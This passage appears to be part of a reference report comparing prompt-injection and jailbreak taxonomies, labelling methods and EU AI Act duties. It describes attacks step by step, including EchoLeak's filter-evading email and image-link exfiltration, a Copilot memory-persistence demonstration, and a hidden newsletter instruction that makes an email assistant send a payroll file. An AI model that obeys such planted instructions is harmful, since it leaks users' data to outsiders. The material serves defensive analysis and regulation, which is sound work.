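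OWASP (2026) presents the list as a practical guide for developers, architects and security teams, and credits hundreds of AI security experts, whose vote largely set the order of the risks. Each risk comes with an explanation, attack scenarios and defences. According to a reference page, *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, the entries describe risks and do not set a baseline of controls, so an organisation can't derive a test plan directly from them.

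The ten entries also mix several axes. SC Media gives the seven that follow the top three as:

- supply chain risks
- data and model poisoning
- unbounded consumption
- misinformation
- hidden context exposure
- weaknesses in vectors and embeddings (the numerical indexes that systems use to find relevant documents)
- improper output handling

Misinformation is an effect, poisoning is a method, and improper output handling is a software flaw. A single injection could involve all three.

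OWASP numbers risks by rank, so a risk's identifier changes when its rank does. Excessive agency was LLM06 in 2025 and ranks third in 2026. A contract that requires tests for "LLM06" without giving a year could refer to two different risks.

OWASP released a second list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, on 9 December 2025. It covers systems that act through tools, and its identifiers run from ASI01 to ASI10. Damianakis and Psounis left it out of their comparison of attack taxonomies because it classifies the risks of agentic applications rather than attack text. On that reading, an ASI label describes what can go wrong with the agent more than the text that caused it. The firm could use the list to decide whether the email assistant should have a "send" function, but would still need LLM01 or something similar to describe the newsletter.

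### MITRE ATLAS

ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems) follows an attacker's progress through a system. A *tactic* is what the attacker is trying to achieve at one stage, and a *technique* is how the attacker tries to achieve it. *Prompt Injection*, a page in an independent framework called Gurple, maps prompt injection to the ATLAS technique "LLM Prompt Injection" (AML.T0051) and the tactic "Execution" (AML.TA0005).

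This design suits investigators, who usually have to reconstruct a series of steps. For the payroll attack, they could use AML.T0051 for the assistant following the instructions in the newsletter and another technique for how the file left the firm. According to Damianakis and Psounis, who used the August 2026 release, ATLAS allows one attack to be classified under several techniques. ATLAS covers direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks, in both standalone models and agents.

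ATLAS also includes numbered case studies of attacks. Case AML.CS0035 concerns data theft through the AI assistant in Slack, a workplace messaging service. The injected text combined an instruction with a fake error message. In AML.CS0051, from February 2026, a web page imitated the control markers of an agent called OpenClaw. The page contained a forged user message, forged agent reasoning and a request to run a command. The resulting script then planted lasting instructions. A reader would learn very little of this from AML.T0051 alone, so much of the useful detail is in the case study.

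### The weakness entry CWE-1427

MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) added CWE-1427, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting", in November 2024. A product has this weakness when it builds prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish users' input from the developer's instructions. The entry gives "prompt injection" as a synonym, although that term refers to the attack rather than the weakness that allows it.

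MITRE classes *CWE-1427* as a "Base" weakness in version 4.19.1 of its catalogue, meaning that it is largely independent of any one technology but specific enough to suggest ways to detect and prevent it. MITRE allows people to use the entry to label real vulnerabilities. CVE Find's *CWE-1427 Detail* (2024), which tracks changes to the catalogue, still lists the entry as "Incomplete" after a revision in April 2026.

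The public record of a vulnerability in a product can name the CWE entry behind it. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists 29 vulnerabilities under CWE-1427. One, published in November 2026, let logged-in users of OpsTree REMS make its chat assistant reveal the hidden system prompt. Another is in Eclipse Theia, a platform for programming tools. According to its record in the GCVE database, an attacker could put prompt templates in a collection of code, and these replaced the AI's system instructions when a user opened the collection.

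The first of these attacks is direct and the second indirect, but CWE-1427 applies to both. The Theia record also names CWE-829, which covers products that include functions from an untrusted source. The payroll attack might also involve CWE-1426, which MITRE defines as failing to check a generative model's output against the security, content or privacy policy. CWE-1426 would be more useful to the firm than CWE-1427 because it points to a check the firm could add before the assistant sends a file.

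The entry's advice is weaker than its definition. It soundly advises designers to treat input that users control as untrusted. But CIRCL's *CWE-1427* shows that it also advises them to remove intentionally misleading or dangerous characters from that input. Inventive HQ's *CWE-1427* reproduces the longer description, which acknowledges that attackers can insert malicious instructions "in plain human language". Removing characters won't stop an attack written in ordinary English, such as a polite request for the payroll file. The advice relies on the mistaken analogy with older injection flaws that David C warned against, and a regulator that required products to be free of CWE-1427 might be demanding something no developer can yet deliver.

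### The MLCommons taxonomy and vendors' catalogues

MLCommons published its jailbreak taxonomy in 2026. According to Damianakis and Psounis, it classifies single-turn jailbreaks, in which the attacker relies on one message, by how the message manipulates the model. Each attack gets only one category. This makes statistics simple because the shares add up to 100%, but whoever classifies an attack that uses two methods has to choose the main one. The taxonomy covers models on their own and leaves out agents and indirect injection. A provider may find it useful for testing a model's safety training but couldn't use it to describe an attack that arrives by email and works by calling a tool.

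Security companies publish more detailed catalogues. CrowdStrike's *Taxonomy of Prompt Injection Methods* lists more than 185 techniques, arranged by direct or indirect route and by the attacker's method of prompting. HiddenLayer's catalogue, APE, covers both direct and indirect attacks on agents. Damianakis and Psounis describe it as organised by the attacker's tactic and objective, and note that it doesn't classify delivery separately. Lakera has published nine categories based on Gandalf, a game in which players try to trick a model. Lakera has kept the raw logs of over 40 million attempts private, so outsiders can't check the categories against the full record. Such catalogues help testers find attacks to try. They are a poor basis for legal categories because one company can rename or remove an entry whenever it likes, and a longer list of techniques also helps to sell its products.

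### The main frameworks compared

The table leaves out OWASP's agentic list because that list doesn't classify attacks. The entries on scope and multiple labels for ATLAS, MLCommons and OWASP's 2026 edition follow Damianakis and Psounis's reading of those frameworks.

| Framework | Are jailbreaks included? | Are accidental injections included? | Is the system's context recorded? | Can one attack have several labels? | Who may change the text? |
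|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 100-2 | Yes | No | Partly: the type of system and the attacker's access | Yes | NIST, which took public comments on the draft |
| OWASP LLM01 | Yes | Yes, in the 2025 edition | No | Yes, one each for delivery, propagation and encoding | The OWASP project and its contributors |
| MITRE ATLAS | Yes | No | Only in case studies | Yes | MITRE |
| CWE-1427 | Only if the attack overrides a developer's instructions | The flaw counts whether or not anyone attacks it | The vulnerability record names the product and version | Yes, a vulnerability can have several | MITRE, with outside contributors |
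| MLCommons | Yes, and little else | No | No | No | MLCommons |

None of these labels shows what the user had asked the system to do. In each framework, someone must decide whether the text was an attack before applying the label, and none of the frameworks requires them to record how they decided.

### The crosswalk of 44 schemes

A *crosswalk* is a table that matches the categories of one taxonomy to those of another. To build theirs, Damianakis and Psounis read every classification of prompt injection and jailbreaks they could find from 2022 to September 2026. They copied out the 1,488 categories of 44 schemes and matched them to their own six construction classes where they could. Of these categories, 779 describe an attack's construction. The other 709 describe other things, such as its delivery, its stage or the attacker's goal.

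Even schemes that classify attacks by construction divide them differently. HackAPrompt, named after a public competition, has 29 techniques, while another early scheme has five. A 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues puts most handwritten attacks into a single category called "manual template". A category in one scheme can also match more than one class in another. For example, a 2023 study of jailbreaks has a category for translation. Damianakis and Psounis assign such an attack to instruction manipulation if the attacker asks the model to translate something, and add obfuscation if the forbidden request is itself in another language, so the 2023 label alone isn't enough to classify an attack under their scheme.

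The widest gap concerns structural spoofing, the imitation of a trusted source. Only eight of the 29 schemes compared in the main table include it as a category. ATLAS does, but NIST and OWASP do not. Yet it appeared in 76% of a sample of 4,000 attacks from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people tried to get past the defences of a simulated email assistant. A deployer that reports its test results under NIST's or OWASP's categories could leave out every attack of this kind without the omission showing.

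Damianakis and Psounis compared these schemes with their own rival taxonomy, which has a class for structural spoofing. The count of eight therefore partly reflects how closely the other schemes resemble theirs. It does not mean that NIST and OWASP exclude such attacks. A forged tool result in a web page is still indirect prompt injection under NISTAML.015, but readers cannot tell from the identifier that the result was forged.

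The totals also depend on what Damianakis and Psounis count as construction. They treat white text on a white background as delivery and invisible characters as construction, because the model receives ordinary text in the first case and altered text in the second. McHugh classifies both as concealment, and under his rule some categories would have counted toward the other total.

Some of the 709 may not be attack categories in the usual sense. The matching for a 2022 scheme includes model settings, such as the maximum answer length, which it places on another axis. The figure is therefore better evidence of variety in what the schemes record than of disagreement among their authors about attacks. Damianakis and Psounis have released the crosswalk in machine-readable form, so others can redo the matching under different rules.

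### What a crosswalk can repair

A crosswalk works well when two frameworks use different names for the same thing. It can also handle new editions of the same framework. For example, OWASP could publish a table showing that excessive agency moved from LLM06 to third place, and a firm could use it to update its old records without reopening any cases.

A deployer that uses NIST's identifiers can also produce totals for OWASP's broader prompt injection entry, because NISTAML.015 and NISTAML.018 both fall within it. This should be routine for an organisation that reports to several bodies. HackerDNA notes that OWASP's 2026 edition already maps each of its risks to NIST, ATLAS, CWE and the agentic list.

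These tables can still mislead when they match names rather than definitions. The Gurple page matches "Prompt Injection" to NISTAML.018, NIST's section on attacks by the system's own user. It does not list NISTAML.015, which covers the kind of attack in the newsletter, so a reader could miss that section. The same page lists six CWE entries, including those for command injection and code injection, so a match may mean only that two entries are related. A careful crosswalk would show whether the two entries in each pair are equivalent, one contains the other, or they only overlap.

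Some links between the frameworks are missing. The page on CWE-1427 in D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defences, lists no related defensive or offensive technique, although MITRE also maintains ATLAS. The page is marked experimental, and adding the links would be a simple improvement.

### What a crosswalk cannot repair

Converting a broad label back into a detailed one doesn't work. If the firm has recorded only "LLM01:2026", a regulator can't use a conversion table to find out whether the attack came from an employee or an outsider, which is needed to choose between NIST's .018 and .015. Someone has to check the original evidence, if the firm kept it.

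Differences in scope cause another problem, as the frameworks' definitions show when applied to three cases:

| Case | NIST AI 100-2 | OWASP Top 10 | CWE | MLCommons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The newsletter makes the assistant send the payroll file | .015 and .039 | Prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency | CWE-1427 and possibly CWE-1426 | None |
| A user coaxes forbidden content out of a model with no system prompt | .018 | Prompt injection | None | A jailbreak category |
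| A supplier's innocent request makes the assistant forward a confidential thread | None | Prompt injection, under the 2025 edition | CWE-1427 | None |

If the firm had one case of each kind last year, it would report three prompt injections under OWASP's definition and two under NIST's. A crosswalk that converted every LLM01 to a NIST identifier would wrongly count the accident as an attack. The firm could correct this only if it had recorded the attacker's goal as "none" for the third case. Likewise, a regulator can't compare totals from two firms that use different frameworks unless both have recorded the cases on which the definitions differ.

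The frameworks also count different things. An OWASP entry is a type of risk, an ATLAS technique is one step in an attack, and a record under CWE-1427 is a flaw in a product. CIRCL's 29 vulnerabilities can't be converted into a number of attacks, because attackers may have used one of them thousands of times and another never. For the flaw in Eclipse Theia, the GCVE record shows no known exploitation. One attack on the email assistant could involve three ATLAS techniques, so adding up techniques would make it look like three incidents.

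A crosswalk between frameworks can't supply information that nobody collected. If a firm's records don't include the authorised task, translating them into another framework won't show whether the assistant disobeyed its user. The same applies to hidden text, false claims of authority and rules left in memory, which only some frameworks record. The person handling the case has to note these details while the email, the user's request and the assistant's settings are still available.

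## Labelling real attacks and checking that the labels agree

Once the email, the user's request and the assistant's settings are on file, someone has to label the attack from these records, and a second person using the same records should choose the same labels. Damianakis and Psounis, Chang and colleagues, and McHugh each give rules for part of this work. The procedure below is this reference's own combination of those rules.

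### The labelling procedure

1. Write down the authorised task, using the user's request and the system's policy. The injected text isn't evidence of either. An attacker may claim that the user has already approved a payment, and Chang and colleagues instruct their labelling model to treat such claims as unproven.
2. Record how the policy treats the source and what the system keeps between sessions. Mail from a colleague's hacked account still counts as trusted if the firm's policy trusts internal mail.
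3. Separate the request, the delivery and the construction. First set aside any text that only repeats the user's own task, because what remains is what the attacker wanted to add or change. Then separate the attacker's main aim from the cover stories that support it. In the payroll attack, the request is to send the file, the delivery is white text in an outside newsletter, and the construction is the way the hidden line words its command.
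4. Assign the labels, and quote the words or the system setting that supports each one. If two people disagree, the quotations show whether they relied on different evidence or read a rule differently.
5. Record what is unknown. Chang and colleagues mark a dimension "insufficient information" when the file lacks something the label depends on. A labeller who fills the gap by guessing from similar attacks makes the statistics look more complete than they are.
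6. Record what the attacker designed the text to do, and then, in a separate entry, what the system did.

A language model can do the labelling, but the attack text then becomes part of its input and might redirect it. Damianakis and Psounis, like Chang and colleagues, tell their labelling models to treat the text strictly as material to classify. Cost is unlikely to be an obstacle, since Chang and colleagues estimate that their four models cost between about 0.1 and 2.5 cents per case.

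### EchoLeak

In June 2025 the security company Aim Labs disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. The public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists it as CVE-2025-32711. Copilot can draw on a user's email when it answers questions, so an outsider only had to email the user and wait for Copilot to retrieve the message.

McHugh describes how the attacker repeated the instructions under headings on many topics in one long email, which made Copilot more likely to retrieve them. According to Damianakis and Psounis, the injection filter missed the instructions because they addressed the human recipient, never mentioned AI and read like routine steps. The email also asked the reader not to mention it, citing compliance. Copilot's answer then included an image link in a format that Copilot's link filter didn't catch. Loading the image sent data to the attacker through a Microsoft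 Teams address that the product's security settings allowed.

The first step of the procedure is difficult here because the attacker wrote the email to come up in answer to many questions, so no single authorised task goes with it. A labeller can write "answer a question using the user's mail" but can't tell whether the attack concerned the same topic as the question. That label has to stay unknown until there is an incident with a specific question.

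The second step is easier. The email came from outside and stayed in the mailbox. Neither Damianakis and Psounis nor McHugh describes any instruction to save anything to Copilot's memory.

### The Copilot memory demonstration

The memory attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot described earlier comes from a 2026 write-up by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. The authorised task is clear because the user asked for a summary of a document about Albert Einstein. Chang and colleagues label the document an untrusted source, and the system keeps a long-term memory. After the user answered yes or no, Copilot stored an instruction that carried over into later conversations and influenced responses containing the user's secrets.

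The request therefore has two parts, saving an instruction now and following it later. Two of the published labels depend on which part the labeller judges.

Chang and colleagues label the attack's intended effect as a change to content only, even though the attack saves something to memory. Under their detailed rules, this dimension ignores actions whose sole purpose is to change the agent's stored state, which another dimension already records. Someone who had read only the short definitions could easily count the save as an extra action and label the attack as intended to change what the assistant does.

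The other is conditionality. Chang and colleagues call the attack conditional because the user's reply triggers the saving. Yet they instruct their labelling model to judge the later harmful behaviour, not the act of saving. Under that rule, the label would depend on whether the stored instruction has a condition of its own, and their description of the case doesn't settle that. The label may well be right, but their explanation relies on evidence that the rule excludes.

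### The labels side by side

In these tables, "published" labels come from the scheme's designers. "Own" labels are this reference's tentative judgments, made by applying the earlier definitions to the published descriptions of the two attacks. NIST, OWASP and MITRE have not endorsed them.

| Framework | EchoLeak | Copilot memory demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 100-2 | NISTAML.015, under privacy (own) | NISTAML.015, under integrity and possibly privacy (own) |
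| OWASP Top 10, 2026 | Prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and improper output handling (own) | Prompt injection, and sensitive information disclosure if secrets reach the attacker (own) |
| MITRE ATLAS | AML.T0051, plus a technique for how the data left (own) | AML.T0051, plus a technique for the change to memory (own) |
| PIAtlas | Instruction manipulation and social engineering (published) | Instruction manipulation and possibly output coercion (own) |

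The last row is marked "possibly" based on a comparable case. Damianakis and Psounis label an attack on GitHub Copilot as output coercion, partly because it scripts what the assistant tells the user before each step. The memory attack similarly makes Copilot ask whether its summary was helpful. A labeller would need the attack's original wording to confirm the label and check whether the other classes apply.

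| Dimension | EchoLeak (all own) | Copilot memory demonstration (all published) |
|---|---|---|
| Source label | Untrusted, if the policy treats outside mail that way | Untrusted |
| Fragmentation | Single payload | Single payload |
| Presentation visibility | Probably visible in the opened email | Visible |
| Instruction interpretability | Directly interpretable | Directly interpretable |
| Conditionality | Probably unconditional | Conditional |
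| Agent state modification | No lasting change sought | Lasting change sought |
| Topic relation | Unknown | Off-topic |
| Intended effect | Content only | Content only |
| Original-task completion | Probably preserved | Preserved |

EchoLeak's repeated instructions still count as a single payload, because each copy was complete and the attack didn't depend on combining them.

### What the labels leave out

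Both attacks have the same NIST identifier, NISTAML.015. A reader who saw only that identifier couldn't tell that deleting the email would remove the source of one attack, while the other could continue after the document was deleted. OWASP's labels also cover information disclosure, but they don't show that EchoLeak needed no click. An ATLAS record could cover most of the steps in either attack if the analyst listed every technique, but the two would again look the same if the analyst listed only AML.T0051.

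The PIAtlas classes describe how EchoLeak's wording worked, but not the automatic retrieval, the image link or the instruction stored in the memory demonstration.

The nine dimensions describe the memory demonstration much better than EchoLeak. They record the demonstration's trigger and its lasting change, so a deployer could see that it needs controls on what the assistant saves. EchoLeak's labels are fairly ordinary, and the data theft appears only as altered content. A firm reading the EchoLeak column would have no reason to check which addresses its assistant's answers can load images from.

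McHugh does record how the data left, and has published his own labels for EchoLeak. Two of them are hard to reconcile with the tables above:

- He lists "structural separators", meaning text that marks off the malicious part from what comes before it. Damianakis and Psounis have a class for fake structure, structural spoofing, and do not apply it to EchoLeak. An ordinary heading might count as a separator without imitating a trusted source, which could explain the difference. They may also have read the email differently, although both cite Aim Labs' account of it.
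- He records "mailbox persistence", because the email remains available for Copilot to retrieve again. Under the nine dimensions, the attack seeks no lasting change, because the mailbox isn't part of the agent's own memory or settings. A form that asked only "did the attack persist?" would get "yes" from one labeller and "no" from the other.

Resolving the first difference requires an agreed definition of a separator and, if the dispute continues, access to the email. The second is easy to fix by asking what remained and where.

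### Agreement on the construction classes

Damianakis and Psounis used a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, to label their 8,663 attack texts one at a time. The model had to quote the words that supported each label, and more than 99.5% of the quotations appear verbatim in the texts. Invented quotations were therefore rare, but the model could still have given real phrases the wrong label.

To check the labels, the first author, Damianakis, practised on 20 texts and then labelled 300 others alone. The sample included extra examples of the three rarer classes. While labelling, Damianakis couldn't see the model's labels or which collection a text came from.

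The main measure of agreement is *micro-F1*, which suits cases where one text can have several labels. It is twice the number of labels that both sides assigned, divided by the total number of labels from both sides:

F1 = 2 × shared labels ÷ (model's labels + human's labels)

"Micro" means adding up the counts for all the classes before dividing, so common classes affect the result most. The published figures for each class imply that the model assigned 800 class labels and Damianakis 776, with 767 in common (own arithmetic). The score is therefore 2 × 767 ÷ 1,576, or 0.97. The model's main fault was assigning too many labels. Of the 42 disagreements, 33 were labels that only the model assigned, including 12 each for obfuscation and social engineering.

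A labeller that marked every text as instruction manipulation, and nothing else, would score well above zero without reading anything. Damianakis and Psounis report that 99.2% of the 4,663 texts in their curated set, which excludes the LLMail-Inject competition, belong to this class. Many texts belong to more than one class, so the shares of the six classes add up to 191.4%. For every 100 texts, this labeller would assign 100 labels, 99.2 of them correct, when it should have assigned 191.4. It would score 2 × 99.2 ÷ (100 + 191.4), or about 0.68 (own arithmetic), compared with the model's estimated 0.98. On the 300 checked texts, where rarer classes are more common, it would score about 0.55, compared with the model's 0.97.

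The model therefore did far more than repeat the most common label. A second measure, Cohen's kappa, supports this. It corrects for the agreement expected by chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.95 over all the class decisions and at least 0.90 for every class.

The results are weaker for the 34 detailed techniques. Micro-F1 was 0.92, but the model and Damianakis chose exactly the same set of techniques for only 56% of the texts, compared with 87.3% for classes. If a regulator required a firm to list every technique in an attack, it could expect two labellers to give different lists in almost half of cases, even if they agreed as often as the model and Damianakis did.

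Errors in labelling individual texts can also distort totals. The model labelled 66.6% of attacks in the LLMail-Inject sample as using social engineering. After Damianakis and Psounis corrected for its disagreements with the human labels, the estimate fell to 59.3%, and the estimate for obfuscation fell from 68.7% to 63.2%. They still found both classes much more common in the competition than in the curated set. But if one firm reported social engineering in 60% of attacks and another in 66%, the difference might come entirely from how they labelled the attacks.

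The model's labels agreed more closely between runs than they did with Damianakis's labels. When it labelled 64 texts twice, micro-F1 between the two runs was 0.99 for classes and 0.97 for techniques. This consistency helps anyone repeating the work, but the model could have made the same mistakes in both runs.

A more serious limitation is that Damianakis also helped to design the taxonomy. The comparison shows that a model given the written rules can closely match a designer's reading of them, but not whether two outsiders would read them the same way, because no other person labelled the sample. Damianakis and Psounis acknowledge this, and they have released the labels, quotations and instructions so that others can repeat the check.

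### Accuracy on the nine dimensions

Chang and colleagues tested four OpenAI models, two of them versions of GPT-5.6, on 1,049 cases. They compared the models' labels with human labels and reported accuracy separately for each dimension and collection.

The test covered less than the nine dimensions suggest. It left out the source label, and fixed rules in the software, not the models, decided fragmentation and interpretability, so full agreement on those two is not evidence of the models' judgement. The cases also overlap heavily. AgentDojo, the public set of agent tests, supplied 949 of them by pairing each user task with each attack goal. Its largest group has 560 cases but only 40 user tasks, which implies 14 attack goals (own arithmetic), so a labeller who misunderstood one goal could repeat the mistake in 40 cases.

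Only five cases came from Trojan Hippo, a collection of attacks that hide in an agent's memory. All four models correctly labelled these attacks as seeking a lasting change, but a model that gave that answer for every case would also have been correct on these five.

Topic relation and intended effect depended most on how the labeller interpreted the user's task. Chang and colleagues publish several disagreements, which show why:

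| User's task | What the attacker asked for | Human label | Model's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a bill | A separate payment that reveals which music service the user subscribes to | Off-topic | On-topic |
| Pay a bill | As much money as possible, sent to the attacker's account | Changes actions | Changes content only |
| Find the email addresses of people invited to an event | An unrelated email, forwarded to an outsider | Task preserved | Task disrupted |
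| Look for another medical appointment | The cancellation of an appointment if a sum has a certain answer, with the sum supplied | Unconditional | Conditional |

The third looks like a plain mistake, because the attacker added an action without telling the assistant to abandon the search. In the fourth, the model relied on the word "whenever", but the attacker had already met the condition by supplying a sum with the required answer. Chang and colleagues count a condition only if it is still open when the system reads the text, and they accept that a different rule would support the model's answer.

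The two payment cases are harder. Both the user and the attacker want the assistant to make a payment, so "on-topic" reasonably describes the first, but under the written rules, sharing a payment tool isn't enough for that label. For the second, Chang and colleagues suggest that the assistant might have to take an extra action, looking up the account balance to find the largest possible amount. This is only a possible explanation, because the person who assigned the label gave no reason.

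The label chosen for the second payment case affects which defence looks adequate. A firm that saw the label "changes actions" might check only which tools the assistant calls, and a call to the payment tool would look normal.

Some of the disagreement is about how broadly to define a topic. Chang and colleagues treat booking a hotel and booking a flight as different topics, though both are travel. They suggest that each provider could set these boundaries for its own product. This would probably help people within a firm agree, but it would make figures from different firms harder to compare. If one travel company counted all bookings as a single topic and another separated hotels from flights, the same attack could be on-topic at the first and off-topic at the second.

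Chang and colleagues scored the models against human labels, but they do not state, in the main text or the appendices, how many people assigned those labels. They also report no measure of agreement between labellers. A model's "error" could therefore be a case on which two careful people would have disagreed.

### The evidence a regulator would need

None of the three works reports how often two people working independently chose the same labels. McHugh reports no reliability test and expects analysts to disagree about where one of an attacker's objectives ends and the next begins.

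Regulators can tolerate less disagreement over labels than researchers looking for gaps in a collection of tests, because a regulator's labels may decide what a firm must do. Suppose a rule required firms to keep evidence for longer after any attack that "persists". With EchoLeak, one firm could follow McHugh's reading and keep the evidence, while another could follow the nine dimensions and delete it. Both could defend their choice, and the second would save money. Penalising the second firm would be unfair if the regulator's own staff couldn't agree on the label.

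A useful study would recruit labellers who had not helped design the scheme, drawn from the groups that would use it, such as deployers' security staff, outside testers and the regulator. They would label the same complete files independently, including the user's request and the system's settings, and discuss disagreements only after recording their first answers. The study should report kappa for each category as well as overall, since agreement on a common label can hide confusion over a rare one. It should also report how often labellers chose "unknown", because a label would be of little use in a rule if they reached high agreement by marking every difficult case unknown.

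The files should include ordinary business messages and accidents as well as attacks. Damianakis and Psounis took their cases from collections of attacks, as did Chang and colleagues, so neither check tested whether people agree that a text is an attack. That decision would determine whether a firm had a prompt injection to report.

Two people with access to the logs should usually agree on whether a message came from outside the firm or whether the assistant saved something to memory. They may disagree more often about whether an attack was "on-topic". Until someone has measured how often people agree on each label, a regulator would be safer attaching duties to facts it can check in the system's records, and collecting the more interpretive labels only for research.

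## What binding law asks of organisations that deploy language models

If the hidden line in the supplier's newsletter made the email assistant send the payroll file to a stranger, a firm in the European Union (EU) could, as of December 2026, be held responsible under data-protection law, and under separate security rules if it is a bank or an insurer. None of these rules mentions prompt injection. They require "appropriate" security or limits on access, so a regulator would have to argue that the firm's precautions fell short. The EU's AI Act comes closer to describing the attack, but its security requirement covers only the providers of some systems and does not apply yet.

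### The security requirement in the AI Act

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it binds companies directly. Its security requirement covers "high-risk" systems, which are either part of certain regulated products (Annex I) or used for a purpose the Act lists (Annex III). The listed uses are in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement, but Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) points out that not every AI system in those areas is high-risk. An assistant that only summarises mail is unlikely to be high-risk, but it could become so if the firm used it to filter job applications.

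The European Commission's *Article 15* reproduces the requirement. High-risk systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. Under paragraph 5, they must withstand "unauthorised third parties" who exploit vulnerabilities to change how the systems are used, what they produce or how well they work. The paragraph then lists attacks and weaknesses that technical measures must address "where appropriate". Prompt injection is not on the list, though it may fit some of the entries:

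| Entry in Article 15(5) | Does prompt injection fit? |
|---|---|
| Data poisoning: manipulating the training data | Only if someone later trains a model on the injected text |
| Model poisoning: manipulating pre-trained components | No |
| Adversarial examples or model evasion: inputs designed to make the model make a mistake | Probably, if obeying the wrong person counts as a mistake |
| Confidentiality attacks | Yes, if the attack is meant to reveal confidential information |
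| Model flaws | Arguably, because the model cannot reliably separate instructions from data |

The third entry is the closest match, but its wording suits image recognition better, where a mistake is a wrong label. An assistant that sends the payroll file has carried out the hidden instruction correctly, and its mistake was to accept an instruction from a stranger. A regulator doesn't have to show that the third entry covers this attack, because "shall include" introduces the list and allows for other attacks, and the general sentence before it describes the newsletter attack well.

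That sentence is less clear about direct prompt injection, and nothing else in Article 15 settles the matter. An employee who talks the assistant out of its rules is an authorised user, so a provider could argue that employees are not "unauthorised third parties". A regulator could reply that nobody authorised the employee to change the rules.

Accidents come under paragraph 4, which requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. Paragraph 5 is a poor fit for the supplier who innocently asked the reader to forward an invoice, because the supplier wasn't attempting to alter anything. Nolte and colleagues conclude in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that robustness and cybersecurity both require resilience against disruptions to performance. A provider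 therefore can't ignore a case just because the sender meant no harm.

These duties belong to the provider. Under Article 16, as reproduced in EduVerse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, providers must ensure that their high-risk systems meet the requirements of the section that contains Article 15.

### What the deployer owes under Article 26

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out what the deployer of a high-risk system must do. Several of its duties bear on prompt injection:

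- Use the system according to the provider's instructions.
- Assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it.
- Monitor the system, and suspend it if there is reason to think that using it as instructed may create a risk of the kind the Act defines.
- Keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, so far as the deployer controls them.

Article 26 doesn't mention cyberattacks, so whether the firm has complied depends largely on the provider's instructions. If they require a person to approve every outgoing message and the firm has switched approval off, it has probably broken the first duty. If they don't mention hostile mail, the firm could follow them exactly and still lose the file. Once the firm learned of the attack, the duty to suspend could apply even though it had done nothing wrong. The firm would also have to tell the provider and the authorities.

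Six months of logs may not be enough to trace an attack on the assistant's memory. If the assistant saves an attacker's rule from a document in March and first acts on it in November, the firm may have lawfully deleted the record of how the rule got there. Six months is the minimum, and the period must also suit the system's purpose, so a regulator could expect firms to keep logs longer for assistants with a lasting memory.

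If EU financial law already regulates the internal governance of a bank or other financial institution, complying with those rules counts as meeting the monitoring duty.

Under Article 25, a deployer also becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system in a way that makes that system high-risk. A firm that bought a general email assistant and used it to rank job applicants could therefore have to meet all the requirements of Article 15.

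A 2026 amendment spelled out what the original provider must give that firm: technical documentation, known limitations and "failure modes", and access for testing. The provider does not have to give any of this if it clearly specified that customers must not turn the system into a high-risk one. The firm would then be responsible for making the system resist prompt injection, even though it cannot retrain the model and has no right under this provision to the original provider's test results.

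### When the duties begin

The amendment comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. It also postponed the high-risk duties, including those in Articles 15 and 26, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for systems linked to the products in Annex I.

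The Act will apply to a high-risk system already on the market or in service by the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If one unit was sold before that date, later units of the same type and model are also exempt as long as the design stays the same. The Omnibus doesn't specify whether replacing the language model inside an assistant counts as a significant change. It should count for prompt injection, because a new model may resist attacks better or worse than the old one. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

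Two other parts of the Act already apply. Article 4 requires deployers to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. It covers every deployer, including one with an ordinary email assistant, except people using AI in "a purely personal non-professional activity" (quoted in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Teaching employees that a summary may contain a stranger's instructions would be a sensible measure, but the Article doesn't prescribe any particular lesson, and since the Omnibus it expressly does not require deployers to guarantee a level of knowledge.

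The other part concerns jailbreaks. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems not designed for this, if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. According to the Omnibus's recitals, which help readers interpret the law, providers must consider foreseeable ways of getting around those safeguards. A deployer breaks the ban only by using the system for the purpose of generating such material. EU lawmakers thus addressed one harmful result of jailbreaking without defining a jailbreak, and gave the duty to prevent that result to the organisation that can change the model.

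### How a standard gives a presumption of conformity

Under the Act, the main way for a provider to show that its security is "appropriate" is to follow a *harmonised standard*, a technical standard that a European standards organisation writes at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission lists the standard in the EU's Official Journal, a system that follows it benefits from a *presumption of conformity*. According to the Commission, this means authorities presume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A provider can still prove compliance in another way.

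The presumption covers only the requirements that the standard covers. For high-risk systems, Article 40 (reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40*) ties it to the section containing Article 15. Article 26 is in the next section, so a deployer isn't presumed to have used a system properly just because the system it bought follows the standard.

No such standard for Article 15(5) was available in the middle of 2026. The draft, *prEN 18282* from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, defines both direct and indirect prompt injection but carries a warning that it is not yet a European Standard. It was opened to comments and a vote in May, and its publication was listed for January 2027. The presumption would apply only after the Commission had also listed the published standard.

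The procedure could also postpone corrections. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a draft standard for the AI Act can skip its final formal vote if the first vote is positive. Comments from the first round then go into the next version. A standard might therefore be published with a gap in its treatment of prompt injection even if someone had already pointed it out.

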